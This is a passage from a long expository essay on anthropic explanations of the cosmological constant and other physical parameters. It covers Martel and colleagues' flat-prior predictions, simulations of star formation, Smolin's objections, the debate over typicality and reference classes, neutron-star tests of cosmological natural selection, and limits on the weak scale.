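In 1995 Vilenkin applied the principle of mediocrity to Λ. If we are typical observers, the relevant density is that of matter when ordinary galaxies formed, and the earliest galaxies are much less important.

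In a numerical calculation published the same year, the cosmologist George Efstathiou estimated how many galaxies would form for each positive Λ. He found that observers should expect Λ to supply between 67% and 90% of the total density, and it has since been measured at about 70%. However, Martel and colleagues report that the calculation contained errors. Efstathiou also considered only observers who measure the same temperature as we do for the radiation left over from the Big Bang, so his prediction used more information about us than the fact that we exist.

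In 1998, Martel and colleagues published the version that later authors usually build on. They assumed a flat prior, so the distribution of observed values is proportional to the number of observers at each ρ_V. They used the fraction of matter that ends up in galaxies as a proxy for the number of observers. They argued that Λ has almost no effect on a galaxy once it has collapsed, so the number of observers per unit of galactic mass should be the same for every Λ.

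The fraction follows from the collapse condition and the spread of initial densities. Observations suggest that the early excesses follow a bell curve with some width σ. For a given ρ_V, the collapse condition sets a smallest excess, δ_min, that can still form a galaxy. In the simplest version of the model, the share of observers who measure a value greater than ρ_V is

exp(−δ_min²/2σ²).

The more detailed version, in which neighboring regions compete for matter, gives a similar curve. Its average is about 3σ³ρ̄ and its median is half that. The middle 90% of observers find values between 0.02 and 3.7 times the average. Very small values are unlikely because, as in any flat distribution, few universes have them.

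For their calculation, Martel and colleagues needed σ for clumps of matter large enough to produce observers. They took the overall strength of the fluctuations from the COBE satellite's map of the leftover radiation and used a model of dark matter to extrapolate to smaller scales. They had to guess how small a suitable clump could be, because a small galaxy may lose its heavy elements when its first stars explode, and nobody knew how large a galaxy has to be to keep them. If only clumps as massive as the bright part of the Milky Way count, the values of Λ that observations favored at the time were 0.01 to 0.04 times the predicted average. According to their table, between 3% and 9% of observers would find a value that low. Smaller clumps vary more in density, so counting them raises the predicted Λ and makes the agreement worse.

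### The case for a flat prior

Vilenkin's general argument for a flat prior applies especially well to Λ, because the values that allow observers span a tiny part of the full range. Even if observers could exist with a Λ a thousand times ours, those values would span only about 10⁻¹¹⁷ of the Planck-scale estimate.

The weak point, as before, is the assumption that zero is not a special value. A prior proportional to a power of ρ_V would vanish or become infinite at zero. Martel and colleagues reply by comparing Λ to the temperature of Antarctic ice. The distribution of temperatures must fall to nothing at absolute zero and at the melting point, which are physical limits, but nobody would expect anything unusual at zero degrees Fahrenheit. In their view Λ = 0 is like zero Fahrenheit, because it is only the point where unrelated contributions happen to cancel. The prior may contain terms that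 grow with ρ_V, but any constant term will outweigh them near zero.

This is a strong argument against a prior that rises or falls sharply near zero without a reason. It cannot rule out a reason that hasn't been discovered, and most physicists expected there to be one when they believed Λ was exactly zero. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) criticizes the method for trying to get a prediction from a lack of knowledge. *Solutions to the cosmological constant problems* is sympathetic to the anthropic approach but calls it incomplete without a particle theory that lets Λ vary and a theory of initial conditions from which to calculate the prior.

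The prior also depends on the choice of variable. Λ is proportional to the fourth power of an energy scale. If that energy were equally likely to take any positive value, the prior for Λ would be proportional to Λ^(−0.75), which strongly favors small values. This prior treats zero as special, so it is the kind the ice comparison is meant to exclude.

### The measurement

In 1998 two teams of astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. They studied type Ia supernovae, exploding stars whose true brightness astronomers can estimate well. Distant ones looked fainter than they would in a universe whose expansion was slowing down, so they had to be farther away. The simplest explanation was a positive Λ that supplies about 70% of the total density, although there is now some evidence that dark energy changes with time.

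Weinberg's 2000 talk gives a 5% to 12% probability of a value as low as ours or lower, depending on the assumptions used to estimate σ. He judged the observed value "a little low, but not implausibly so."

The 1998 distribution was not a blind prediction, because observations had already suggested a range for Λ. Martel and colleagues cite a 1995 analysis that combined several kinds of evidence and favored a Λ of about 65% of the total density, along with an early supernova result that pointed to less than 50%. Their calculation showed that a value in the suspected range would be fairly likely. The argument deserves more credit for an older, vaguer prediction that Λ should be nonzero and within a few powers of ten of the matter density. *Solutions to the cosmological constant problems* quotes a forecast, made well before the supernova results, that Λ would be no more than about ten times the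 present matter density and that "the actual value is likely to be comparable to this upper bound." The measured value is a little over twice the matter density.

Martel and colleagues also said that if Λ turned out to be more than a factor of 100 below the average, they would conclude that the argument did not explain its smallness. Most physicists expected Λ to be exactly zero, which would have met this condition. The physicist Lee Smolin objects that the successful part of the reasoning depends only on the existence of galaxies, so observers add nothing to it.

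### When the fluctuations vary too

The calculation holds every other parameter at the value we measure. Martel and colleagues acknowledge that if other parameters vary independently, their distribution applies only to universes that share our values for those parameters. The most troublesome parameter is the size of the primordial fluctuations, because stronger fluctuations form galaxies earlier, when matter is denser, and those galaxies can survive a larger Λ.

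The typical Λ is proportional to σ³, so doubling the fluctuations raises it eightfold. The table applies the simple exponential formula, starting from a 10% chance of a value as low as ours. The last column assumes that every size of fluctuation in the table is equally common.

| Fluctuations, relative to ours | Typical Λ, relative to the first estimate | Share who see a Λ as low as ours | Observers at all values of Λ, relative to our fluctuations |
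|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1/8 | 34% | 1/8 |
| Same | 1 | 10% | 1 |
| Double | 8 | 2.6% | 8 |
| Ten times | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

Most observers would then live in universes with much stronger fluctuations and a much larger Λ than ours, and our universe would be a rare exception, unless strong fluctuations are rare enough in the prior to outweigh the factor of σ³ or are bad for observers. They may well be bad for observers, because they make galaxies form earlier and denser, and stars in a dense galaxy pass close to one another more often, which can disrupt planets. But then the prediction for Λ depends on how many close encounters life can survive, which is much harder to calculate than the collapse of a ball of matter.

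The σ³ rule applies to the matter that collapses, and star formation may not follow it. Oh and colleagues simulated universes with our Λ but weaker fluctuations, chosen to reduce the final amount of structure as much as a higher Λ would. The two changes affected the history of star formation differently. *Star Formation in the Multiverse* (2008) models that history in universes with different values of Λ, the fluctuations and the curvature of space. Such a model supplies the observer proxy for a test that varies all three parameters, but the test also needs a joint prior for them.

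### Loeb's test with dwarf galaxies

The early calculations got reasonable probabilities partly by assuming that observers live only in galaxies about as large as the Milky Way. In *An Observational Test for the Anthropic Origin of the Cosmological Constant*, Loeb proposed checking this assumption in our universe. Dwarf galaxies were forming at a redshift of about 10, when matter was roughly a thousand times denser than today, so they could have formed even if Λ were a thousand times larger. Once formed, such a galaxy stays bound despite the expansion and has billions of years to make stars and planets.

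Loeb proposes identifying nearby descendants of those early galaxies, perhaps including some old star clusters, and looking for planets in them. Astronomers can detect a planet when it dims its star by crossing in front of it, or when its gravity briefly magnifies a more distant star. If planets are as common there, per unit of stellar mass, as in the Milky Way, then a Λ a thousand times larger would not prevent planets from forming. With a flat prior, the chance of a value as low as ours would then be about one in a thousand, and Loeb would reject the standard version of the argument with 99.9% confidence.

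That figure holds only if a universe with a much larger Λ makes as many observers as ours does. If every Λ between one and a thousand times ours gave only a tenth as many, the chance would be about 1%. Loeb estimates that about 10% of ordinary matter had gathered into star-forming galaxies by redshift 10, comparable to the share now in stars, so the reduction might not be large. But most of those early galaxies later merged into bigger ones, and the few that stayed isolated may be unusual. Finding out how many early galaxies would have survived under a larger Λ would require simulations.

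The evidence Loeb cited was thin and mixed. The Hubble Space Telescope had found no Jupiter-sized planets crossing stars in the cluster 47 Tucanae, but astronomers had found a planet orbiting a pulsar in another old cluster, Messier 4. *On the Habitability of Our Universe* (2016) still describes the test as one for the future. A positive result would undermine the assumption about large galaxies, but it would not rule out anthropic explanations of Λ in general, because a different prior could restore the agreement. A lack of planets would support the assumption, but only for the kinds of system that astronomers had searched.

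### Stars in simulated universes

Later studies replace the fraction of matter in galaxies with the number of stars, including those in small galaxies. They change Λ, keep the early universe the same and calculate how gas turns into stars. *Testing anthropic reasoning for the cosmological constant* (2016) used a semi-analytic model, which describes the gas and stars in each clump of dark matter with simplified formulas. The other three studies in the table use either full simulations of gas and gravity or a simpler set of equations that can cover far more values of Λ. All the studies in the table use a flat prior and count observers per unit of matter.

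| Study | Method | Largest Λ modeled (times ours) | Median Λ (times ours) | Share who see our value or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Testing anthropic reasoning for the cosmological constant* | Semi-analytic; stars present at 15 billion years | Wide range | 9–12 | 7–10% |
| Barnes and colleagues | EAGLE simulations to 20.7 billion years, then extrapolated | 300 | 45–59 | 2–2.5% |
| Oh and colleagues | Enzo simulations to about 100 billion years, then extrapolated | 100 | 8 | 13% |
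| Sorini and colleagues | Equations for star formation over all time | 100,000 | 539 | 0.5% |

*Galaxy Formation Efficiency and the Multiverse Explanation of the Cosmological Constant* (Barnes, Elahi and colleagues, 2018) used the EAGLE code, which includes the energy that exploding stars and growing black holes put back into the surrounding gas. In our universe, star formation peaked 3.5 billion years after the Big Bang, but the expansion began to accelerate only at 7.6 billion years. By then, galaxies were gaining new matter from their surroundings at only about a tenth of the peak rate. A Λ ten times larger would therefore affect the expansion too late to prevent most stars from forming. Barnes and colleagues also cite a companion study, *The impact of dark energy on galaxy formation* (2017), which compared universes with and without Λ, for the finding that star formation would have declined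 after its peak even without Λ.

Stellar explosions and black holes blow gas out of galaxies, and when Λ is large, the expansion of the universe tends to carry that gas away before it can fall back. *Modelling the expulsion of baryons from haloes* (Veenema, Sorini and Bose, 2026) tested a simple model of this process against six of the EAGLE universes, with Λ from zero to 100 times ours, and found that Λ becomes the main cause of gas loss at ten times our value or more. But the total number of stars falls significantly only above about 30 times our value. With a flat prior, far more universes have a Λ between our value and 30 times our value than have a Λ below ours.

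Sorini, Peacock and Lombriser (2024), in *The impact of the cosmological constant on past and future star formation*, found an even slower decline. In their model, our universe will eventually turn 23% of its ordinary matter into stars. The share peaks at 27% when Λ is a tenth of our value and drops below 5% only when Λ is more than 100 times our value. They conclude that either the anthropic approach is wrong or other parameters must vary as well.

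The studies disagree about how quickly star formation drops at large Λ, and the range of Λ they consider adds to the difference in their results. When Barnes and colleagues extrapolated beyond 300 times our Λ, their median rose to about 200, which would also lower their 2% probability. The length of time covered has a small effect, since stopping the count at 20.7 billion years raises Sorini and colleagues' result only from 0.5% to 0.7%. Sorini and colleagues' model does not explicitly treat black holes, which could suppress late star formation in universes with a large Λ and so raise the probability. But the simulations of Oh and colleagues also leave out black holes and give 13%, so black holes cannot fully explain the difference.

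The prediction passes the usual 5% test in two of the four studies and fails it in the other two. It seems premature to call the prediction either successful or refuted until the models give similar numbers of stars for a Λ a few hundred times the observed value.

The same model also bears on a related puzzle, why we live when the densities of matter and empty space are so similar. Sorini and colleagues find that this similarity would not be typical in other universes. With a Λ 100 times ours, half of all stars would have formed by about 20 billion years, when empty space would be some 10¹⁴ times denser than matter. An anthropic argument therefore has to explain the low value of Λ first, because the time stars take to form does not explain the coincidence on its own.

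### What the calculations derive and what they assume

The collapse condition comes from general relativity, and the initial fluctuations and the amount of ordinary matter come from measurements of our universe. The star-formation results are less secure because simulations cannot follow individual stars, so they use approximate recipes that researchers adjust to match galaxies in our universe. Barnes and colleagues defend using the same recipes for other universes because gas clouds that form stars are far too small to be affected by Λ. That argument is reasonable for the clouds, but the recipes also cover winds and black holes, whose effects depend on a galaxy's surroundings.

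The flat prior doesn't come from any theory, and changing it affects the result more than any of the astrophysics does. If Sorini and colleagues replace it with a prior proportional to Λ^(−0.75), the probability of a value as low as ours rises from 0.5% to 39%. They warn against choosing a prior just because it makes our value more probable, and say they know of no compelling argument for the Λ^(−0.75) prior.

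The choice of measure has an equally large effect. Martel and colleagues said that they had not thought through the problem of infinite universes and suggested counting astronomers per fixed amount of ordinary matter. Barnes and colleagues also tried two rules that count only observers inside a limited region. One uses the causal patch, the region from which signals could still reach a chosen place in the future. Under these rules, the share of observers who see our Λ or less rises from about 2% to between 73% and 93%, depending on the rule and the model of observers. Little of this change comes from Λ's effect on star formation. When Barnes and colleagues gave every universe the star formation of a universe with no Λ, the median Λ for the causal patch moved only from 0.34 to 0.37 times our value. The rule favors a small Λ because a larger one shrinks the region. *Multiverse Predictions for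 Habitability* weights universes by 1/√Λ, since the region within an observer's horizon contains fewer protons when Λ is larger. This has a similar but milder effect.

Using stars as a proxy for observers is another assumption. Counting entropy instead, or allowing for unfamiliar kinds of life, could change the weights. Barnes and colleagues weighted stars by the heavy elements available to make planets, but this changed their result only from 1.9% to 2.5%.

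All four star-formation studies also leave out negative values of Λ, although a prior that is flat around zero makes them as common as positive ones. A universe with a negative Λ stops expanding and collapses, so observers can exist only if it lasts long enough for them to evolve. Martel and colleagues thought it plausible that observers would be much more likely to find a positive value, but they did not calculate the probability. John Peacock did in 2007, and found a significant probability of observing a negative Λ. If he is right, the percentages in the table apply only to observers who find a positive value, and the theory also has to explain why we are among them.

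## The argument that anthropic theories cannot be refuted

The calculations for Λ treat a low probability as evidence against the theory, so a result of 0.5% counts as a failure and 13% does not. In his 2004 essay *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle*, Lee Smolin argues that anthropic explanations based on a multiverse are not science, because no possible observation could count against them or show them to be false.

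### Smolin's argument

Smolin criticizes theories in which there is a very large collection of universes with almost no contact between them. In these theories, the parameters vary at random across the collection, and ours are rare. He argues that no experiment could contradict such a theory, because whatever we discover about our universe, at least one universe in the collection has that property. He thinks a statistical test doesn't help either, because the theory already implies that our universe is improbable.

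Smolin (2012), in *A perspective on the landscape problem*, reaches the same conclusion by sorting the properties of a universe into two classes. Some matter to life, such as the fine-structure constant and the difference in mass between the proton and the neutron. We already know that their values permit life, so measuring them doesn't test an anthropic theory. Others hardly matter to life, such as the masses of the electron's heavier relatives. Under such a theory, these are random, so it makes no prediction about them.

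He also gives a physical reason to expect randomness. In the usual account of the multiverse, new universes form at energies of at least 10¹⁵ GeV, while a proton's mass is equivalent to about 1 GeV. All known particles are practically massless by comparison, so their exact masses can't affect which universes form.

This argument has gaps. A universe can be rare in the whole collection but ordinary among the universes that contain observers, which are the only ones an anthropic prediction covers. The two classes also leave out parameters, such as Λ, that affect how many observers exist but not whether any do. A universe with ten times our value of Λ would still have plenty of stars. Even for a parameter with no effect on life, a theory that specifies a distribution will make some values improbable.

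### Deleting the premise about life

If anthropic theories predict nothing, some of their predictions still seem to have come true. Smolin replies that the successful arguments never needed their premise about life. He breaks down Hoyle's prediction of the carbon resonance roughly as follows:

1. Life needs carbon.
2. The universe contains a lot of carbon.
3. Stars can make that much carbon only if the carbon nucleus has a certain energy level.
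4. Therefore the level exists.

Steps 2 and 3 imply step 4 without step 1. If experimenters had not found the level, physicists would have looked for a mistake in the calculation or for another source of carbon, such as collisions between neutron stars. They would have had no reason to question whether life needs carbon. Adding other universes to step 1 makes no difference, because step 4 still doesn't depend on step 1.

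Weinberg's bound on Λ has the same structure. Galaxies are plentiful, and they could not have formed if Λ were more than a few hundred times today's density of matter, so Λ must be smaller than that. Smolin says that a robot or a disembodied spirit could make this argument. If Λ had turned out to be larger, physicists would have had to explain how galaxies formed anyway, perhaps through stronger primordial fluctuations. That explanation would not have involved other universes.

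He is right about the bound, but the later prediction does depend on observers. The existence of galaxies is as compatible with a Λ of exactly zero as with the value astronomers found. The distribution that favored a nonzero value exists only if Λ varies between universes and we are like a random draw from the observers in them.

Smolin also objects that the distribution changes too easily. He cites calculations in which the probability of a Λ as small as ours falls from about 10% to about 1 in 10,000 when the size of the primordial fluctuations also varies. In 2012 he added that people who can choose which parameters vary will always find some version that fits. This is a serious objection to the prediction for Λ, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that no measurement can count against an anthropic theory. If a theory in which both parameters vary gives a Λ as small as ours a probability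 of 1 in 10,000, measuring such a Λ is a good reason to reject the theory.

### What an improbable measurement refutes

A fair coin can produce any sequence of heads and tails, so no sequence contradicts the hypothesis that a coin is fair. But a fair coin gives 70 or more heads in 100 tosses only about once in 25,000 tries, and anyone who saw that result would suspect that the coin was biased. Vilenkin applies the same reasoning to a multiverse with his 95% range. A measurement outside that range is evidence against the theory, even though some universe somewhere has that value.

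Weinstein points out that such a result refutes only the combination of the theory and the assumption that we are typical. A defender can keep the theory and conclude that we are unusual observers. Weinstein imagines a multiverse in which 100,000 kinds of universe contain observers, nearly all of them aliens, and only 17 kinds can support humans. What we measure is unusual for observers in general but ordinary for humans. Someone will therefore count the measurement against the theory only if they think we should be typical of all observers, rather than just of humans.

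All scientific tests rely on assumptions besides the theory being tested. An astronomer with a strange result may blame the telescope, but can check it by pointing it at a familiar star. No one has a similar check for the assumption that we are typical observers. Smolin argues that this assumption is useful only if it is more reliable than the physics it helps to test, and he doubts that it is. Most people are typical in some ways and unusual in others, and they find out which by observation.

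Weinstein would drop the assumption that we are typical observers and take into account everything we know about ourselves. Any theory that gives our universe a nonzero probability then predicts that we will see what we do see. He acknowledges that a success of this kind doesn't confirm the theory. But we could then refute only a theory that gives our universe zero probability, so most of Smolin's complaint applies to Weinstein's proposal too.

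### Humans and Jovians

Friederich's *Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology* retells an example from Bostrom that shows why typicality is attractive. A dungeon holds 100 prisoners, 90 in cells painted blue on the outside and 10 in red ones. A prisoner who knows only this should be 90% confident of being in a blue cell. Suppose that all the prisoners instead thought the two colors equally likely, and each paid 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if their own cell was red. Together they would spend $50 and win $10. Bostrom points out that only 90% confidence protects the prisoners as a group from a sure loss of this kind. Vilenkin applies the same reasoning to universes.

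Hartle and Srednicki (2007) object in *Are We Typical?* that this way of reasoning can lead to absurd conclusions. Suppose one theory of how life develops implies that there are intelligent beings in Jupiter's atmosphere, and another implies that there are none. If the first theory predicts 1,000 Jovians for every human, and we are a random draw from the intelligent beings in the solar system, our chance of being human is 1 in 1,001 under the first theory and 100% under the second. If the two theories start out equally probable, noticing that we are human makes the odds 1,001 to 1 against Jovians, before anyone has looked at Jupiter.

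Hartle and Srednicki call this mistake the selection fallacy. Nobody drew us from a pool of humans and Jovians. Our data include the number of humans and nothing about the number of Jovians, so a theory should get credit only for making the human data probable. They note that both of them are human, and that it would plainly be wrong to multiply by the factor of 1 in 1,001 twice. They also cite the astronomer Christiaan Huygens, who in 1698 assumed that Earth was a typical planet and concluded that the other planets must have inhabitants and something like water.

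Their objection is persuasive about Jupiter, but in a large multiverse it makes testing much harder, as one of their own models shows. A universe goes through many cycles, each either red or blue, and in each cycle there is a chance p that observers exist. We exist and see red. If n cycles are red, the probability that someone sees red is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The table compares a theory in which all of 100 cycles are red with one in which only 10 are, starting from equal odds.

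| Chance of observers in each cycle | Someone sees red, if all 100 are red | Someone sees red, if 10 are red | Final probability that all are red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 1.0% | 91% |
| 10% | Almost 100% | 65% | 61% |
| 50% | Almost 100% | 99.9% | 50% |

Someone who assumes typicality would get 91% in every row, because a typical observer always sees red under the first theory and only a tenth of the time under the second. Without typicality, seeing red becomes weaker evidence as observers become more common. If both theories have infinitely many red cycles, someone is certain to see red under either one, so seeing red does not favor either theory. Hartle and Srednicki accept this result. But an infinite multiverse probably contains our data somewhere under almost any theory that permits them, so dropping typicality altogether leads back to Smolin's conclusion.

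### How much the assumption changes a prediction

Azhar (2014), in *Prediction and typicality in multiverse cosmology*, uses dark matter to show that Weinstein's proposal does not avoid the problem. Dark matter is the unseen material that outweighs ordinary matter about five to one, and it could consist of more than one kind of particle. Suppose there are two kinds, whose densities vary independently between universes. Suppose also that the probability of each density, measured per factor of ten, rises as the density to some power β. Azhar fixes the total at the amount we observe, as Weinstein would recommend, and asks how the two kinds share it. If the first kind makes up a fraction s of the total, the probability of that division, relative to the most probable one, is

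[4s(1 − s)]^β.

This is greatest at s = 1/2, so anyone who expects the most probable outcome will predict equal amounts of the two kinds. Aguirre and the cosmologist Max Tegmark had concluded the same from a similar calculation. Someone who allows that we may be unusual will make a different prediction. With β = 2, a division 10% as probable as the equal one gives one kind 91% of the dark matter, and a division 1% as probable gives it 97%. Azhar concludes that physicists have to state their assumption about typicality even when they take all our data into account.

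Vilenkin's 95% standard gives a weaker prediction than equal amounts of the two kinds of particle. If β = 2 and the power law holds down to small densities, the rarer kind makes up at least 9% of the dark matter in 95% of the universes with as much dark matter as ours. If experiments showed that one kind supplied 99% of our dark matter, the split would be one that fewer than one in a thousand of those universes match or exceed in unevenness. That would be strong evidence against the theory for anyone who assumes typicality, but someone who doesn't assume it could keep the theory.

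### Choosing the reference class

Jaume Garriga and Vilenkin, who defend typicality, pointed out that the absurd conclusion about Jupiter disappears if a theory's initial probability is proportional to the number of observers it predicts. In the example, the theory with Jovians would start with a 1,001-to-1 advantage, which exactly cancels the penalty. But the same rule would make a philosopher almost certain, without any experiment, of any theory that predicts vastly more observers than its rivals. Garriga and Vilenkin acknowledge this difficulty.

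In later work, Srednicki and Hartle suggested testing assumptions about typicality against data, the same way we test theories. Friederich replies that these assumptions cannot be tested, because there is no fact about which observer we were "likely" to be. A coin, by contrast, has a real bias that repeated tosses can reveal. A prisoner who learns that her cell is blue stops considering the red ones, but she does not learn whether prisoners are typical.

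Friederich proposes that the reference class should contain exactly those observers who we could be, given our background information and the theory under test. Since we know that we are human, Jovians are not in the class, and our being human is not evidence against their existence. The prisoners belong in one class despite their different memories, because none of them can rule out being in any of the cells.

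The rule alone does not allow a test for a parameter such as Λ, because our background information includes the measured value, and so everyone we could be lives in a universe with that value. Friederich therefore allows us to set the measurement aside and reason from the rest of what we know. He admits that there is no single best way to decide what to set aside. The choice should at least leave a class of observers that physicists can identify in practice, and theories whose initial probabilities they can reasonably judge.

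Setting aside Λ meets these conditions fairly well, because physicists before 1998 had not yet measured it. It is much less clear what we would know if we set aside the fact that we are human, such as whether we would still have the results from particle accelerators that humans built. This proposal seems the most workable of them, and it favors predictions that physicists make before the measurement. It still requires them to work out which observers exist in universes very different from ours.

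### Comparing rival theories

Vilenkin's 95% standard judges each theory on its own. Barnes (2017), in *Testing the Multiverse*, favors the Bayesian approach, which compares theories by how probable they make our data. Bayes' theorem gives

P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × P(theory),

where P(theory) is the probability of the theory before we consider the data. If the theory leaves a parameter open, P(data | theory) is an average over all the values the parameter could have had, weighted by how probable the theory makes each one. A theory that could have accommodated almost any value therefore gets little credit for accommodating ours.

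The invented multiverse from the first section shows how the two approaches can disagree. There, x ranges from 0 to 1,000, observers exist only below 10, and the predicted distribution is (10 − x)/50. At x = 9 the probability density is 0.02. Only 1% of observers find a value that high, so the theory fails the 95% standard. A rival theory that spreads its probability evenly from 0 to 10 has a density of 0.1 there, five times as high. But if the only rival is a single universe in which x could have been anything from 0 to 1,000, the rival's density is 0.001, and the same measurement favors the multiverse by at least 20 to 1.

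Much of that advantage comes from counting the existence of observers as evidence. Barnes counts it because his background knowledge includes mathematics and theoretical physics but nothing about this universe. Someone who takes the existence of observers for granted may get a different answer. Suppose the chance that a single universe contains observers is proportional to 10 − x. Given that observers exist, the single-universe theory then predicts the same distribution as the multiverse theory, so the measurement favors neither.

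A Bayesian comparison also needs an initial probability for each theory and a prior for each free parameter. Hartle and Srednicki warn that the theories' initial probabilities can strongly influence the result in cosmology, where data are scarce. Barnes notes that nobody can spread probability evenly over an infinite range, and that the choice of variable also matters, as it did for Λ. For a multiverse, P(data | theory) still depends on a measure and an assumption about typicality. Hartle and Srednicki would treat each choice of measure or typicality assumption as a separate hypothesis with its own initial probability. This shows how much of a conclusion comes from the choice rather than the data, though it does not settle which choice is right.

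### A multiverse theory that could fail

Smolin thinks a multiverse theory is testable if nearly all of its inhabited universes share some property that observers don't need and that would be improbable in a random collection. His own theory, cosmological natural selection, is meant to meet this condition. In this theory, every black hole produces a new universe with slightly different parameters, so universes that make more black holes have more descendants. After many generations, almost every universe should have parameters for which most small changes would reduce the number of black holes.

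One prediction of Smolin's theory concerns neutron stars, the dense remnants of exploded stars. Above some maximum mass, a neutron star collapses into a black hole, so a lower maximum means more black holes. The maximum may depend on the mass of the strange quark, a heavier relative of the quarks in ordinary matter. If the strange quark is light enough, kaons, particles that contain it, gather in the star's core and make the core easier to compress. Observers don't need the strange quark to be light, because it has little effect on chemistry. Smolin's theory still predicts that it is light, and finding a sufficiently heavy neutron star would refute that prediction.

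The predicted limit has changed over time. In *Using neutron stars and primordial black holes to test theories* (1997), Smolin wrote that a pulsar (a neutron star that emits regular radio pulses) above 2.5 solar masses would refute the theory. *The status of cosmological natural selection* (2006) put the predicted maximum at about 1.6. In *Kaon Condensation, Black Holes and Cosmological Natural Selection* (2008), Brown, Lee and Rho wrote that a star of about 2 solar masses or more would cast serious doubt on both the kaon theory and Smolin's, or simply falsify them. Astronomers then measured a neutron star at 1.97 solar masses. In 2012 Smolin changed the prediction to less than 2, because newer calculations with kaons allowed maximums up to that value. He added that some less precise measurements near 2.4 would contradict the theory if astronomers confirmed them.

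The heaviest well-studied candidate is close to that figure. Romani, Beleznay and colleagues (2025), in *PSR J0952-0607*, measured its mass at 2.35 ± 0.11 solar masses, about three standard errors above 2. Their result depends on a model of how the pulsar heats its companion star, and on spectra with considerable scatter. A cleaner method uses the delay in a pulsar's radio signal caused by its companion's gravity. The heaviest pulsar measured this way has a mass of 2.08 ± 0.07 solar masses, only about one standard error above 2. Romani and colleagues also describe a pulsar whose estimated mass fell from 2.01 to 1.81 when radio timing replaced a method that relied on the companion's spectrum.

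Other recent evidence points to a maximum above 2 solar masses. *Maximal mass of neutron stars constrained by neutron star observations* (2026) combines several kinds of data and favors a maximum of 2.2 to 2.3. *Quantum-Gravity-Inspired Effects in Neutron Stars* (2026) treats stars near or above 2 as firmly established, but the value of 2.35 as more dependent on models. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report an unseen object of about 2.2 solar masses in *Discovery of a likely supermassive neutron star in a remarkably wide binary*, though it could be a small black hole. The limit of 1.6 is clearly wrong, and the limit of 2 is probably wrong too.

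In *Cosmology of self-replicating universes in black holes*, Bramante and Raj (2024) say that Smolin's original tests, taken at face value, have arguably falsified his theory. They defend a modified version and consider the neutron-star test weak. Lowering a neutron star's maximum mass might add few black holes, because exploding stars may rarely leave remnants of 2 to 5 solar masses. They also argue that changing one parameter at a time is a poor test of a system that evolved. In an experiment with kestrels, for example, adding eggs to the nests led to fewer grandchildren. In 2004 Smolin had considered saving the theory in a different way, by assuming that the strange quark's mass cannot vary independently. He regarded this as ad hoc unless a well-supported fundamental theory required it.

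Smolin's test also relies on typicality, the assumption that our universe is typical of the inhabited universes his theory produces. A heavy neutron star therefore refutes the theory only in combination with that assumption, as Weinstein says of anthropic predictions. But the theory implies that almost all universes share the predicted property, so a defender who gave up typicality would have to claim that ours is a very rare exception.

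## Universes unlike ours that could still have stars and chemistry

Bramante and Raj criticize Smolin's neutron-star test for changing one parameter at a time, and most anthropic arguments do the same. A typical calculation finds the point at which stars or nuclei disappear as that parameter changes. Aguirre, in *The Cold Big-Bang Cosmology as a Counter-example to Several Anthropic Arguments*, gives two reasons why universes beyond that point may still be habitable. When several parameters change together, one change can offset the harm done by another. And when a parameter differs by many powers of ten, rather than one or two, different physical processes can produce the same result.

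### Which changes make sense

The string theorist Bert Schellekens has proposed that we can legitimately vary the parameters of the standard model, alone or together, because the theory remains mathematically consistent when they take other values. The quantities of nuclear physics, such as the strength of the force between two protons, follow from these parameters, mainly the masses of the light quarks and the energy scale of the strong force, so we can't vary them freely. For example, no theory makes the nuclear force twice as strong and keeps everything else the same.

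The deuteron, the nucleus of heavy hydrogen, consists of one proton and one neutron, and it is only weakly bound. According to *Unbinding the Deuteron* (2008), strengthening one repulsive part of the nuclear force by about 7% would break it up. The paper doesn't treat this apparent fine-tuning as anthropically significant, because the change doesn't correspond in any obvious way to a change in the standard model.

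Schellekens is less confident about cosmological parameters, such as the size of the primordial fluctuations, because no established theory allows them all to vary independently. The rule also covers only which universes have properties we can meaningfully calculate, not which ones exist.

### How large the weak scale can be

The Higgs field fills all of space, and the masses of the electron and the quarks are proportional to its average strength, 246 GeV. Physicists call this value the weak scale because it also determines how weak the weak force is, which turns neutrons into protons in radioactive decay. The weak scale poses a problem much like that of Λ, because it is only about 10⁻¹⁷ of the Planck energy, although quantum effects should make it far larger.

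In *Anthropic considerations in multiple-domain theories and the scale of electroweak symmetry breaking*, Agrawal, Barr and colleagues proposed an anthropic explanation for the weak scale. They varied only the Higgs mass parameter, which sets that scale, and kept all the dimensionless parameters fixed, including the couplings that determine how strongly each particle responds to the Higgs field. The quark and electron masses therefore rise and fall with the weak scale. They considered a universe viable if complex elements could exist and form in it.

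The upper limit comes from the stability of neutrons. Write v for the weak scale as a multiple of ours. *The anthropic principle and the mass scale of the Standard Model*, a longer paper by the same four physicists, estimates that a neutron decaying into a proton and an electron releases

Q = 2.5v − 1.7 MeV.

The first term grows with v because a neutron has a down quark in place of one of the proton's up quarks, and down quarks are heavier. In our universe Q is about 0.8 MeV, so free neutrons decay. Neutrons in most nuclei don't, because the nuclear binding energy is about 8 MeV per particle. Q reaches 8 MeV when v is about 4, and Agrawal and colleagues put the limit on v for stable nuclei at roughly 5.

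| Weak scale, relative to ours | What the universe contains |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | No ordinary hydrogen and many free neutrons, but deuterium and heavier elements could exist |
| 0.5 to 1 | Complex nuclei; below about 0.7 to 0.85, two protons or two neutrons can also bind |
| 1 to 5 | Fewer and fewer stable nuclei; the deuteron falls apart somewhere between 1.4 and 2.7 |
| 5 to 1,000 | Only hydrogen |
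| Above 1,000 | Only an inert element resembling helium |

The Higgs mass parameter can also have the opposite sign. Electrons would then be more than a billion times lighter, and chemical bonds would be so weak that they could survive only after space had cooled for about 10²³ years. By then the stars would probably have burned out. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the viable range is narrow and that our value is fairly typical of it.

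Thibault Damour and John Donoghue refined the upper limit in *Constraints on the variability of quark masses from nuclear binding* (2007) by calculating how heavier quarks weaken nuclear binding. *The Fine-Tuning of the Universe for Life* (2021) gives their allowed range as 0.78 to 3.3, in units of 10⁻¹⁷ Planck masses. It lists our universe's value as 1.0, but that value, 246 GeV, is 2.0 in these units, so the range is about 0.4 to 1.6 times ours.

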